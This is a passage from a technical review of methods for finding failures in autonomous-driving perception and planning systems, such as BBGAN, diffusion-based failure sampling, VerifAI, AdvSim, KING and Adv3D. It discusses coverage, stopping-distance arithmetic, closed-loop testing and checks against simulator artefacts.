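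BBGAN is therefore a good way to produce failures, but the results don't support the claim that it learns all of them or even all of the worst ones. Hamdi and colleagues could have tested this directly with the 2,820 bicycle failures that the first generator never used in training, by counting how many had a generated setting nearby.

### What the failing settings reveal

A tester can identify the causes of failure from the generated settings if the parameters are easy to interpret. In the driving test, small changes to the camera's height and pitch mattered most and weather mattered least. Hamdi and colleagues attribute this to the driving network's training, which included several kinds of weather but only one camera position. An engineer could train the network with different camera positions or mount the camera more precisely on each vehicle.

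YOLOv3 tended to fail on objects viewed from above, from either the front or the rear, and when the light produced strong reflections. Colour had little effect, though BBGAN more often generated colours close to the background's. The drone failed on sharp turns. Tracks with only three points can't turn very sharply, but BBGAN still made the drone fail by placing the gates close together.

Such a diagnosis is useful only if it holds for other objects of the same kind. To test this, Hamdi and colleagues trained BBGAN on one 3D model and applied the settings it learned to another. They varied the camera and light angles in one experiment, and the camera angles and the position of a pole that hid 15% of the image in a second. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of failures with the learned settings, then with random settings.

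| Learned on | Tested on | Camera and light | Camera and pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | Detailed car | 0.0 / 26.0 | 36.0 / 32.4 |
| Detailed car | Simple car | 90.4 / 70.4 | 77.2 / 58.0 |
| Simple motorbike | Detailed motorbike A | 0.8 / 10.4 | 90.8 / 37.2 |
| Simple motorbike | Detailed motorbike B | 3.2 / 13.2 | 94.0 / 39.6 |
| Detailed motorbike A | Simple motorbike | 95.2 / 53.2 | 100 / 52.0 |
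| Detailed motorbike B | Simple motorbike | 64.8 / 53.2 | 100 / 52.0 |

Camera and light settings learned on the simple car made YOLOv3 fail 96.4% of the time on that car but never on the detailed one. On all three detailed models, settings learned on simple models caused fewer failures than random settings. A narrow generator makes such poor transfer more likely, because a small cluster of viewpoints can fall entirely outside another model's failure region. Settings transferred better from detailed to simple models, partly because YOLOv3 often fails on simple models anyway.

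The pole experiment on motorbikes gave much more consistent results, perhaps because a pole in the same place hides a similar part of each motorbike. Hamdi and colleagues conclude that most attacks transfer between similar objects, but this holds more clearly for the pole than for viewpoint and light.

Hamdi and colleagues also photographed toys with a mobile phone and a lamp, using angles learned in the virtual scene. In the example they show, YOLOv3 gave a toy car and its rendered counterpart the same wrong label. YOLOv3 failed on 21% of photographs of a toy motorbike taken at the learned angles and 4.3% of those taken at random angles. They don't give the number of photographs, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance. But the random angles provide a baseline, which a few striking photographs would lack.

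### Measuring coverage

Later researchers measured coverage directly. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) studied an automated parking system with three scene parameters: the car's speed, a pedestrian's speed and the time when the pedestrian starts walking. They tested a dense grid of settings to locate the failures, then measured the average distance from each known failure to the nearest one found by a search, so a search that found hundreds of failures in only one small region of the settings would score badly.

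They tested Pareto search, which optimises several scores at once. In the parking test, the scores are the car's distance from the pedestrian and its speed at the closest point. The search favours settings that no other setting beats on one score without doing worse on the other. Failures fill an area in a plot of the two scores, but these settings lie only on a curve. As the search converges on the curve, it explores little of the rest of the area, which includes less extreme failures.

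The results were consistent with this argument. The standard Pareto method covered the failures less well than random sampling under one definition of failure and equally well under two stricter ones. On a second task, recognising handwritten digits, random sampling was better under all three definitions. Rewarding variety narrowed the gap by 52.1% on average, but random sampling still did at least as well.

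*TESTNAV* (2026) seems to contradict this, since its Pareto search clearly beat random search, scoring 0.704 to 0.510. But those scores measure how quickly each method recovered the Pareto curve, the trade-off between harm to the system and fidelity of the altered input. A method can find that curve quickly and still cover the rest of the failure region poorly.

### When failures are rare

Random sampling works in these tests because failures are common. A well-designed vehicle may fail so rarely that random sampling finds nothing. Researchers who study such systems usually start with a distribution p(x) that gives the likelihood of each disturbance x, such as a sequence of errors in another car's measured position. They want to sample from

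p(x | failure) ∝ 1[x causes failure] · p(x)

where the bracketed term is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. BBGAN's target is the special case in which every setting within the allowed ranges is equally likely. With a realistic p(x), the samples would also show which failures are more likely to occur, though the result would depend on whether p(x) matched real conditions.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that is rewarded for causing a failure and for choosing likely disturbances. It can find failures quickly but often converges on one kind. The cross-entropy method fits a Gaussian, or a mixture of Gaussians, to the most dangerous samples and draws new samples from the fitted distribution. This is similar to BBGAN's boosting, but a simple distribution may not match a complicated failure region.

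*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a diffusion model, which starts with random numbers and removes noise in small steps until they form a plausible disturbance. Like BBGAN, the method (DiFS) trains on the samples that bring the system closest to failure. In each round, it keeps roughly the most dangerous 30% to 50% of the new samples, along with earlier ones that pass the same threshold. The threshold never becomes stricter than failure itself, so mild failures remain in the training data alongside severe ones.

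Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 failures by ordinary random sampling to measure how much of the failure region each method covered. Coverage is the share of these failures with at least one generated sample nearby. They also measured density, which is high when the generated samples fall where real failures are common.

A simulated lunar lander shows why failure rate alone is misleading. Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail 91.2% of the time but covered only 3.1% of the known failures. DiFS made it fail 66.7% of the time and covered 87.6% of them. Finding the known failures took about 2 billion simulations, or 520 days on one processor core, so testers usually can't check coverage this way on a large driving system.

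*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to different starting positions at a four-way junction. The vehicle under test enters from the south, and another car from one of four directions. A diffusion model generates errors in the other car's measured position and velocity. The table shows the failure rate with random errors and with generated ones, and then the share of reference failures that the diffusion model and the cross-entropy method covered.

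| Other car enters from | Random failures (%) | Diffusion failures (%) | Diffusion coverage (%) | Cross-entropy coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145 | 21.3 | 80 | No failures found |
| North | 0.0757 | 0.48 | 90 | 48 |
| West | 0.00217 | 0.94 | 43 | 24 |
| East | 0.00925 | 1.6 | 78 | 38 |

When the other car came from the south, random sampling needed 707 million simulations to find 1,028 failures, or about one failure per 690,000 runs. The diffusion model produced about one failure in every five runs. When the car came from the north, the diffusion model raised the failure rate only about sixfold after 90 hours of training. The cross-entropy method found failures almost three times as often as the diffusion model in that case, but covered about half as many of the known failures. When the car came from the west, even the diffusion model missed more than half of the known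 failures.

Most of these tests use simple driving software, but *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive stress testing and DiFS to a commercial truck's planning software. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the search adds errors to that vehicle's position as perceived by the truck. The likely errors grow with distance. At 50 metres, their standard deviation along the road is 2 metres.

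Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, though this is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.15%. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of its 300 test runs, compared with about 3% for DiFS. But its collisions followed a similar pattern, while those DiFS found were more varied and required much likelier errors. Each DiFS collision cost an estimated $0.52 in computing, compared with $0.02 for adaptive stress testing. DiFS produced only nine collisions in its test, so there is little evidence about how much of the failure region it covered. Braking could not have prevented four of them, and Warner and colleagues blame the planner for the other five.

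A sample of failures can also help to estimate how often the system fails under p(x). If the search draws disturbances from a different distribution q(x), importance sampling corrects for the difference:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ 1[xᵢ causes failure] · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

If the search draws a disturbance 100 times as often as it would occur under p(x), each failure from that disturbance counts as one hundredth of a failure. But if the search never samples one kind of failure, the formula leaves it out and the estimate is too low. BBGAN's failure rate can't be corrected this way because an ordinary GAN doesn't provide q(x). *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guaranteed error bounds for a finite number of samples. These bounds show how far the estimate may be from the true rate under the assumed p(x), but not whether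 p(x) is right.

### Describing groups of failures

Failures are more useful to an engineer when they can be sorted into a few recognisable groups. BBGAN's scene parameters already have plain meanings, but a sequence of position errors is harder to interpret. Warner and colleagues therefore applied principal component analysis, which finds the main ways the sequences differ, to 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing. They then grouped the patterns and converted each group back into a typical sequence of errors.

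Warner and colleagues found three groups of error sequences, which differed mainly in errors along the road. The groups' typical sequences caused collisions in every scenario tested, so they contain something the planner handles badly. But the collisions all came from the search that had settled on one pattern, so the three groups may be variants of that pattern. The first three components explained only 40% of the variation in errors along the road. The sequences also included rightward errors that weren't needed for the collision, which Warner and colleagues attribute to the search method. An engineer still has to find out what conditions would make the sensors produce such errors.

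Other researchers start with descriptions of scenes. *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023) generates images of particular kinds of car to find groups that a detector handles badly. It found some that detectors missed altogether or labelled as boats, benches, beds or trains. The pipeline used plain backgrounds before more realistic ones, which helps to show whether the car itself causes the failure.

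*Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) extends this to whole driving scenes. It controls attributes such as a car's type and position, and varies the other details across several images of each scene. A combination of attributes counts as a systematic error only if the detector consistently does badly on it. Across 1,200 scenes, one version of the YOLOv5 detector did worse than two others on the two-car errors that were found, although it did better on standard measures. Hamdi and Ghanem's maps showed a similar mismatch between accuracy and robustness.

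These methods need a list of attributes in advance, so they can't discover a cause missing from the list. Error slice discovery instead starts with a model's mistakes on existing images and looks for what they have in common. Earlier methods group images by the features a network computes from them, and people then name the groups. *HiBug2* (2025) argues that such groups are often incoherent because the features mix several properties. For example, a group might contain both dark cars and wet roads without showing which one causes the errors.

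Language models can suggest the descriptions. According to *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method called Domino groups images with similar errors using CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and then retrieves descriptions that fit each group. FACTS first amplifies the tested model's biases to make the groups easier to find. *CB-SLICE* criticizes these methods for relying on outside models that have no information about how the tested model reaches its answer. For example, "cars at dusk" could accurately describe a group of images even if the detector fails because the cars are partly hidden.

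In driving, one image can contain many objects, and the detector may miss only one of them. *GH-ESD* (2025) therefore looks for groups of failures among individual objects rather than whole images. A language model proposes possible causes from descriptions of image regions, and a second model that handles both images and text checks whether each cause applies to a specific region. The paper also introduces a test set of failure groups that experts identified from the real mistakes of several detectors, so researchers can compare the automatic groups with human judgements.

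Predicting new failures is a stronger test of a description. *HiBug2* reports about 500 groups of errors for CLIP and also predicts groups that were absent from the original test images. The image classifiers it tested performed up to 64.6% worse on these predicted groups. This is the largest fall, so it doesn't show how often the predictions were right.

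## From a missed object to a crash

An engineer can learn from a description such as "cars at dusk" when a detector fails, but not whether the vehicle will then hit anything. That depends on where the object is, how fast the vehicle is moving and how long the detector keeps missing the object.

Suppose a vehicle travels at v = 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and brakes at a = 6 m/s², starting t seconds after an obstacle comes into view. The distance it needs to stop is

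d = vt + v²/(2a) = 15t + 18.75 metres

If a parked car blocks the lane 40 metres ahead, a vehicle with a one-second delay stops in time, after 33.75 metres. With a 1.5-second delay, it needs 41.25 metres, so it hits the car at about 4 m/s. With a two-second delay, it hits the car at about 10 m/s.

The longest safe delay is 1.42 seconds. At ten scans per second, the detector could miss the car five times in a row and the vehicle would still stop in time, but 15 misses in a row would cause a crash even if the brakes then responded instantly. Misses are rarely independent, since an object on the car's roof or an awkward viewing angle can hide the car in scan after scan. If they were independent and the detector missed the car in half of all scans, the chance of 15 misses in a row would be about one in 33,000.

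The same 1.5-second delay is harmless if the parked car is 60 metres ahead or in another lane. A false detection can also be harmless on an empty road but dangerous if it makes the vehicle brake hard with a lorry close behind.

Most of the tests on recorded scans are open-loop, meaning the system's output doesn't affect what it senses next. If the human driver in the recording slowed down for the parked car, the scans show the car from that driver's position, even if the tested system would have braked later. In a closed-loop test, the system controls a simulated vehicle, and the simulator produces each new scan or image from the vehicle's latest position. Hamdi and colleagues' driving test in CARLA was closed-loop. Cheng and colleagues also used CARLA driving scenarios but measured only detection.

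### Searching for the errors that matter

Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, argue that testers should look for perception errors that make the whole system break a safety requirement. One of their examples is an emergency braking system that uses a camera and an image classifier. They require the vehicle to stay at least 2 metres from any obstacle ahead, and write this in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time:

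G₀,T (‖x_ego − x_obs‖ ≥ 2)

Here x_ego and x_obs are the positions of the vehicle and the obstacle, and G₀,T means "at every moment from 0 to T". The classifier's output isn't part of the requirement, so a wrong label counts as a violation only if it brings the vehicle too close to the obstacle.

A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values, so testing every possible image is infeasible. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia narrow the search by first analysing the vehicle without the real classifier. They find the situations in which it would be safe with a classifier that is always right, and those in which it would be safe even with one that is always wrong. The situations that are safe only with the perfect classifier form the region of uncertainty, where the real classifier's errors could determine whether the vehicle is safe.

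In the stopping example, suppose the vehicle needs half a second to react even with perfect perception. It then stops within 26.25 metres, so it keeps the 2-metre gap if the parked car comes into view at least 28.25 metres ahead. If the parked car comes into view any closer, the vehicle breaks the requirement whatever the classifier does. If the parked car is far enough to the side in another lane, the vehicle is safe whatever the classifier does. The region of uncertainty therefore contains cars in the vehicle's own lane that come into view at least 28.25 metres ahead.

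A second search looks for misclassified images within this region and passes them back to the vehicle model, which checks whether each error leads to a violation. If none does, the method updates the region and repeats both searches until it reaches an answer or runs out of time.

This assumes that a classifier that is always wrong produces the worst behaviour, which isn't necessarily true. Such a classifier would always report an obstacle on an empty road, so the vehicle would never move off. A classifier that made the same error only once, while the vehicle was travelling at full speed, could make it brake suddenly and be hit from behind. The region of uncertainty would exclude this case.

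Dreossi, Jha and Seshia tested the braking system by moving a car along and across the road in synthetic images and varying the brightness. Inception-v3 misclassified the car in several images. In one, the car was too far away to be a hazard. In another, it was slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough to cause a violation, but a test of the classifier alone would count both errors equally.

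Another of their experiments shows why it helps to record more than whether the vehicle crashed. They trained a small network to recognise cows on the road and used it for emergency braking in a driving simulator. They then retrained it on images it had misclassified. The retrained network reached about 92% accuracy on its validation images, but the vehicle still hit an obstacle placed in one of the difficult positions. However, it braked earlier and hit the obstacle at a lower speed than before. In the stopping example, the vehicle would also still crash if the delay were cut from 2 seconds to 1.5, but at less than half the impact speed.

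### Scenic and VerifAI

To search over whole driving situations, a tester needs a way to describe them. If 12 cars had random positions and angles, many would face sideways or overlap. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents a programming language for describing these situations. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes and over how the vehicles in them behave. One line can place a car 20 to 40 metres ahead of the camera and up to 10 metres to either side, and the car faces along the road by default. The program can also set conditions that every scene must satisfy.

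A tester can make the program as general or specific as necessary. For example, the program for bumper-to-bumper traffic in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) sets a distribution for the gaps between cars and picks the location from all three-lane roads in a city. Programs can also describe movement. In *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020), a badly parked car pulls out into the lane of the vehicle under test. That vehicle follows its lane until something comes within a set safety distance, which triggers a separate collision-avoidance behaviour.

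Scenic passes the layout to a simulator, which can generate camera images or LiDAR point clouds. A companion toolkit, VerifAI, runs the simulations and searches for failures. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes the toolkit's four parts: the scene parameters, the search methods, a monitor that scores each run against a requirement, and a table of the failures found.

The monitor can return a number instead of a pass or fail. For the 2-metre requirement, the natural score is the smallest gap during the run minus 2. A run with a closest approach of 3.5 metres scores 1.5, and one with 0.5 metres scores −1.5. A small positive score means the run nearly failed, so the search can try similar settings next. Hamdi and colleagues' driving score, by contrast, had only six possible values, so many different runs got the same score.

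In one VerifAI test, a simulated vehicle has to steer around a broken-down car behind some traffic cones. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones from camera images, and the vehicle starts to change lanes when they are less than 15 metres away. The search could slightly change the position and angle of every object, and could also change the colour of the broken-down car and the vehicle's speed and reaction time. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the vehicle changed lanes too late and hit it.

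This finding is more useful than a list of misclassified images because it connects a visual cause to a collision. But Dreossi and colleagues describe it as one counterexample and don't say how often an orange car caused a crash in the other settings. The same error might have been harmless at a lower speed or with a faster reaction.

Researchers have since used the two tools together on larger systems. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) connected them to a flight simulator to test an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft on the ground using camera images. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compared language models of different sizes at writing Scenic programs for CARLA. Using models to write these programs could save testers work, but someone has to check each program because it may run without errors and still describe the wrong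 situation.

### Moving other vehicles and simulating the scan again

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) searches over the paths of other road users in recorded traffic. Moving a vehicle also changes what the LiDAR can see. In one example, the search changes how a bus drives, and the tested vehicle then hits a pedestrian crossing the road.

AdvSim describes each path with a bicycle model, which simplifies a vehicle to one front and one rear wheel that can't slide sideways. At each time step, the search chooses the other vehicle's acceleration and how quickly its steering changes. It can also shift the starting position by up to 5 metres along each axis, the speed by up to 5 m/s and the heading by up to 45°. The path must stay on the road and avoid other road users, but these limits still allow reckless driving.

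For each new path, AdvSim deletes the vehicle's points from the recorded scan and fills the gap with simulated returns from the background. It then adds the vehicle at its new position, keeping only the nearest return along each laser beam. The search usually seeks paths that maximise both the collision cost of the tested system's plan and how far that plan departs from the human driver's path. Bayesian optimisation guides the search, which runs the system 75 times per scene.

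Wang and colleagues tested four systems on 409 scenes. IL predicts the vehicle's own path directly from LiDAR and map data. NMP also detects other vehicles and predicts their movements, with one network trained for the whole task. PLT has a separate planner, and P3 predicts which areas are occupied instead of drawing boxes. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which each system's plan led to a collision within three or five seconds, first in the original scenes and then in the altered ones.

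| System | Within 3 seconds | Within 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| IL | 5.7 / 8.9 | 20.4 / 25.2 |
| NMP | 2.6 / 14.2 | 14.5 / 42.2 |
| PLT | 1.3 / 5.5 | 12.1 / 31.6 |
| P3 | 0.8 / 3.9 | 8.5 / 32.0 |

On average, the altered scenes raised the five-second collision rate from 13.9% to 32.8%. Wang and colleagues describe this as an increase of over 200%, but by their own figures the rate rose 136%, to about 2.4 times the original.

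The test was open-loop: each system received one second of LiDAR data and produced a five-second plan, which the simulator carried out unchanged. A real vehicle would keep scanning and revise its plan as the other car moved. For P3, 28 of the 32 percentage points come from collisions after the third second, when a working system would have had the most time to react. Even in the original scenes, which the human drivers got through safely, P3's plan led to a collision 8.5% of the time. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing plans than for estimating how often a vehicle would crash.

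They also do not show that perception caused the collisions. P3's score for locating occupied space fell only from 64.9 to 63.2 in the altered scenes, while its collision rate almost quadrupled. A tester could check this by giving the planner the true positions of all road users and rerunning the same scenes, as in the perfect-classifier analysis. If a collision still happens, better detection would not have prevented it.

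Some of the altered scenes were difficult only for the system they targeted. Scenes made for IL led P3 into a collision 6.8% of the time, less often than the original scenes did. Scenes made for P3 transferred better and raised PLT's collision rate from 12.1% to 22.2%.

### Letting the vehicle react

KING, a method from Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), also changes the paths of other vehicles, but the tested system drives throughout the search and can brake or steer in response. Each CARLA scenario lasts 20 seconds, divided into 80 time steps. The search chooses the steering and acceleration of one, two or four other vehicles at every step, which makes 640 values for four vehicles.

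It minimises a quantity with three parts. The first is the average distance between the tested vehicle and the nearest other vehicle over the whole run, which pulls the tested vehicle towards a collision. The second and third penalise the other vehicles for getting too close to one another and for leaving the road. A search succeeds only if the tested vehicle crashes and the others stay on the road without hitting each other. None of the parts penalises driving on the wrong side or ignoring a red light, and head-on collisions were among the most common results.

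CARLA doesn't provide gradients, so KING calculates them through a bicycle model. It works out how a small change in another car's steering would alter that car's distance from the tested vehicle if the tested vehicle repeated its actions from the last run. It then changes the steering and runs the scenario again, letting the tested vehicle react. Including this reaction in the gradient would be more accurate, but each step would take longer. With three minutes of computing per scenario, KING found a collision in 75.8% of scenarios with the full gradient and 82.5% with the approximate one.

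Random search found a crash in 66.7% of scenarios, and the best method without gradients found one in 68.3%. KING beat that method by 14 percentage points, which Hanselmann and colleagues report as a 20% higher success rate. The high rate for random search suggests that the tested system was easy to crash once other traffic behaved differently than it had in training.

These figures are all for AIM-BEV, a driving network that receives the true positions of nearby vehicles on an overhead grid, so it can't make a detection error. Hanselmann and colleagues also tested TransFuser, an end-to-end model. It takes simulated camera images and LiDAR scans and outputs points for the vehicle to follow, with no list of objects in between.

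With four other vehicles, both systems crashed in at least 80% of scenarios, compared with about 17% on an existing set of busy junctions in CARLA. AIM-BEV crashed about as often even with perfect information, so TransFuser's crashes aren't evidence that its sensing failed. In one example, TransFuser didn't slow down for a car that had stopped in the middle of a junction. It may not have registered the car, or it may have registered it but not learned to brake for it. If a system has a separate detector, a tester can check whether it output a box for the car. With an end-to-end model, the tester has to change the scene, for example by removing the stopped car, and see whether the driving changes.

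Some scenarios also depended on exact timing. The other vehicles repeat the paths that the search found, so a tested vehicle that arrives slightly earlier or later may miss them. When Hanselmann and colleagues gave AIM-BEV extra training on ordinary traffic alone, its collision rate fell to 57% on a set of scenarios that had all previously caused crashes. That training did not target dangerous situations, so many of these crashes probably disappeared because the network drove a little differently.

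### Could a driver have avoided the crash?

A search that controls other vehicles can always cause a crash by making one of them swerve into the tested vehicle at the last moment, but testers learn little about the system from such a crash.

The stopping formula can show whether braking could have prevented a crash. At 15 m/s the braking distance is 18.75 metres even with no delay. If a car cuts in and stops 15 metres ahead, no driver could brake in time, though one might be able to steer around it. Warner and colleagues made a similar distinction when they sorted their truck planner's collisions.

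AdvSim excludes any altered path that would hit the tested vehicle if it followed the human driver's original route, so every altered scene has at least one collision-free route. But the human driver chose that route in the original traffic. A driver facing the altered traffic might be unable to tell that this route was safe, and might reasonably brake or swerve into a collision.

KING uses a rule-based driver that knows the true state of the traffic and can forecast the other vehicles' movements. This driver failed in about 20% of scenarios, leaving roughly 60% in which the tested system crashed and the rule-based driver did not. Hanselmann and colleagues describe the 20% as having no feasible alternative, but one program's failure doesn't prove that. The same driver collided on 3.7% of routes through the existing busy junctions. Its successes can also overstate how many crashes a human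 driver could have avoided, because a human would not have its information.

Whether better detection could have prevented a crash can depend on when the test begins. VerifAI's developers, Dreossi and colleagues, recreated a 2017 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a driver turning left hit a self-driving car that was going straight through a junction. Two lanes of stopped traffic hid each car from the other until just before the impact. If the test starts when the other car becomes visible, no detector could have prevented the crash. If it starts a few seconds earlier, a cautious driver might have slowed down because of the blocked view. The researchers varied the cars' starting positions to find out how early a warning from equipment at the junction would have to arrive for the car to stop in time.

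### Changing a vehicle's shape while the system drives

Adv3D changes how a vehicle appears to the LiDAR without altering the traffic. Sarva, Wang and colleagues (2023), most of them at the self-driving company Waabi, built digital copies of 100 real highway drives from LiDAR recordings. In each copy, they replaced the nearest vehicle ahead with a shape chosen by a search algorithm, simulated the LiDAR scans and let the self-driving system drive.

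As in SHIFT3D, a short code determines the shape. Sarva and colleagues derive the code by applying principal component analysis to a collection of computer models of vehicles, and they keep each number in the code within the range found in that collection. This excludes arbitrary lumps but still allows combinations of features that no real vehicle has. They acknowledge that some shapes had defects such as oblong wheels.

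Over each run, the search adds up errors in detecting vehicles, errors in predicting where they will go, and discomfort in the planned path. Discomfort combines sideways acceleration with jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Errors about other vehicles also count, because a new shape can block the view of them. Each search runs the scenario 100 times.

To find out whether closed-loop testing matters, Sarva and colleagues repeated the search with the tested vehicle fixed to its recorded path. They then tested both sets of shapes with the system driving. System A draws boxes around vehicles and System B predicts occupied areas, but both use the same planner.

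| Measure | Original shapes | Found open-loop | Found closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, average precision (%) | 88.2 | 88.3 | 80.1 |
| System A, sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 0.194 | 0.207 | 0.265 |
| System A, jerk (m/s³) | 0.331 | 0.337 | 0.401 |
| System B, mean average precision (%) | 83.1 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| System B, sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 0.263 | 0.279 | 0.308 |
| System B, jerk (m/s³) | 0.315 | 0.424 | 0.431 |

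For System A, the shapes found by open-loop search had almost no effect once the vehicle could leave its recorded path, probably because it then saw them from distances and angles that the search had not covered. The case for closed-loop testing is weaker for System B, since both sets of shapes raised jerk by nearly the same amount.

These results show that shape alone can make the driving less smooth, but they don't show that it causes crashes, because none of the figures is a collision rate. A sideways acceleration of 0.265 m/s² is less than 3% of gravity, and few passengers would notice it. Averages can hide a few violent manoeuvres, though, and Sarva and colleagues show one case in which a tiny car led the vehicle to brake hard.

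In another experiment, on ten of the drives, Sarva and colleagues tested whether the shapes that harm detection most also harm driving most. They ran the search with each of the three costs separately and then with all three together. The last two columns describe System A's planned path.

| What the search tried to worsen | Average precision (%) | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
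| Nothing (original shapes) | 88.7 | 0.261 | 0.294 |
| Detection | 69.6 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| Prediction | 83.1 | 0.254 | 0.412 |
| Planning | 86.7 | 0.324 | 0.434 |
| All three | 75.4 | 0.411 | 0.410 |

The shapes designed to disrupt detection cut average precision by 19 points but hardly affected the planned path. Those designed to disrupt planning lowered average precision by only two points, yet raised jerk by almost half. Ranking the shapes by detection error would therefore have put the ones that disturbed driving most near the bottom.

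In a single drive, Sarva and colleagues tried all 746 shapes in their library of ordinary vehicles. The worst shape cut average precision from 98.7% to 52.7%, but jerk stayed at 0.090 m/s³. Only Bayesian optimisation found a shape that also raised jerk, to 0.111 m/s³. The library result suggests that a detector can fail badly on an ordinary vehicle shape, and that the failure may not affect the ride.

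The other vehicles in these drives mostly repeat their recorded movements, so a car behind won't slow down if the tested vehicle brakes. Sarva and colleagues let the other vehicles react in only one drive. A newer framework from Anagnostopoulos and colleagues makes it easier to combine sensor attacks with simulated traffic. It links CARLA to a traffic simulator and a simulator of radio messages between vehicles, and it can send altered LiDAR data to outside driving software. It can also falsify GPS positions and create "ghost" vehicles that exist only in radio messages. But the published evaluation measures a LiDAR detector's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether any of these attacks would make a vehicle crash.

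## Checking that a failure is real

A crash in a simulator may come from a fault in the driving system or in the simulator itself. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways simulation can mislead a tester. A false alarm is a simulated failure that doesn't happen in reality, so engineers waste time on it. False confidence arises when the simulator is less demanding than the real world and never produces failures that real vehicles have.

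It makes sense to start with the easy checks, which are running the test again, comparing it with a control, changing the random seed and trying a second model, all on the same computer. If the failure persists, it may be worth finding out whether the scene could occur and paying for a better simulator or a day on a test track.

### Repeating the test

Simulators don't always give the same result twice. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) repeated identical CARLA scenarios and found that the paths of cars and pedestrians varied from their average by up to 59 centimetres under some conditions. The variation stayed acceptably small only when the computer used no more than 75% of its capacity and the simulation stopped at the first collision.

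Estimates of how often this changes a test's result vary widely. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), 1% to 5% of the simulated driving tests, depending on how failure was defined, passed on some runs and failed on others. Osikowicz and colleagues found potentially inconsistent results in a third of their CARLA scenarios, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

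A search makes chance failures a bigger problem because it collects the settings that failed. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 settings, where 20 always fail and the other 980 each have a 2% chance of failing. The search finds about 40 failures, and about half of them are flukes. If the tester runs those 40 again, the 20 consistent failures remain, along with fewer than one fluke on average.

Occasional failures can have causes other than the simulator. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, five runs of the same test produced different paths even though the simulator was deterministic. The variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. A vehicle that hits a pedestrian in one of 50 identical encounters has a serious fault, so testers should report how many runs failed rather than discard inconsistent tests.

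### Controls, seeds and other models

A control is the same kind of change made without optimisation. For a point attack, the tester can move each point as far as the attack moved it, but in a random direction. For a pose attack, the control is a random pose from the same range. For an adversarial object, it is a plain object of the same size, such as the sphere that accounted for much of the damage in the rooftop tests.

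The control should also get as many attempts as the search. If a search tries 100 shapes and keeps the worst, that shape should be compared with the worst of 100 random shapes, because a single random shape has had only one chance to cause a failure. Both shapes then need testing on new scenes.

Small samples can make a useless search look effective. For example, a detector might miss an optimised object in 12 of 20 scenes and a plain one in 7 of 20. Even if both objects were equally hard to detect, a gap at least this large in the search's favour would occur about one time in ten. With the same percentages over 200 scenes per object, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

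The random seed matters in training as well as in the search, because two copies of a detector trained from different seeds can make different mistakes. For example, the rooftop object transferred only partly between two copies of PIXOR. A failure that disappears in a retrained copy is still real for any vehicle that uses the original, but it is weak evidence about the detector's design.

Testing a second model helps locate the cause. If detectors with different designs miss the same car, the cause is probably something they share, such as their training data or the small number of points on the car. The second model needs its own control.

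### How simulated LiDAR differs from a real scan

*Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference with scans from driverless racing cars in Las Vegas. The researchers used the cars' GPS tracks to replay the laps in a simulator, so each real scan had a simulated counterpart with the cars in the same positions. They trained detectors on either the real or the simulated scans, five times each because the results varied between training runs. The table shows the mean average precision (%) of PointRCNN at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

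| Training data | Tested on real scans | Tested on simulated scans |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans | 52.0 | 62.5 |
| Simulated scans | 38.2 | 96.8 |

Huch and colleagues emphasise that training on simulated scans lowered scores on real ones by almost 14 points. The top row matters more to a tester, because a vehicle's detector usually learns from real data. The detector trained on real data scored about 10 points higher in simulation than in reality, so its simulated score gives false confidence. Some of the gap may come from the labels, though. The GPS and LiDAR weren't synchronised, so some of the boxes on the real scans were out of place, and the detector could lose points for a correct answer.

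The gap also depends on distance. For detectors trained and tested on real scans, average precision fell from 90.4% within 33 metres to 16.3% beyond 67 metres. For those trained and tested on simulated scans, it fell only from 99.9% to 89.5%. A simulated test at long range could therefore miss many real failures.

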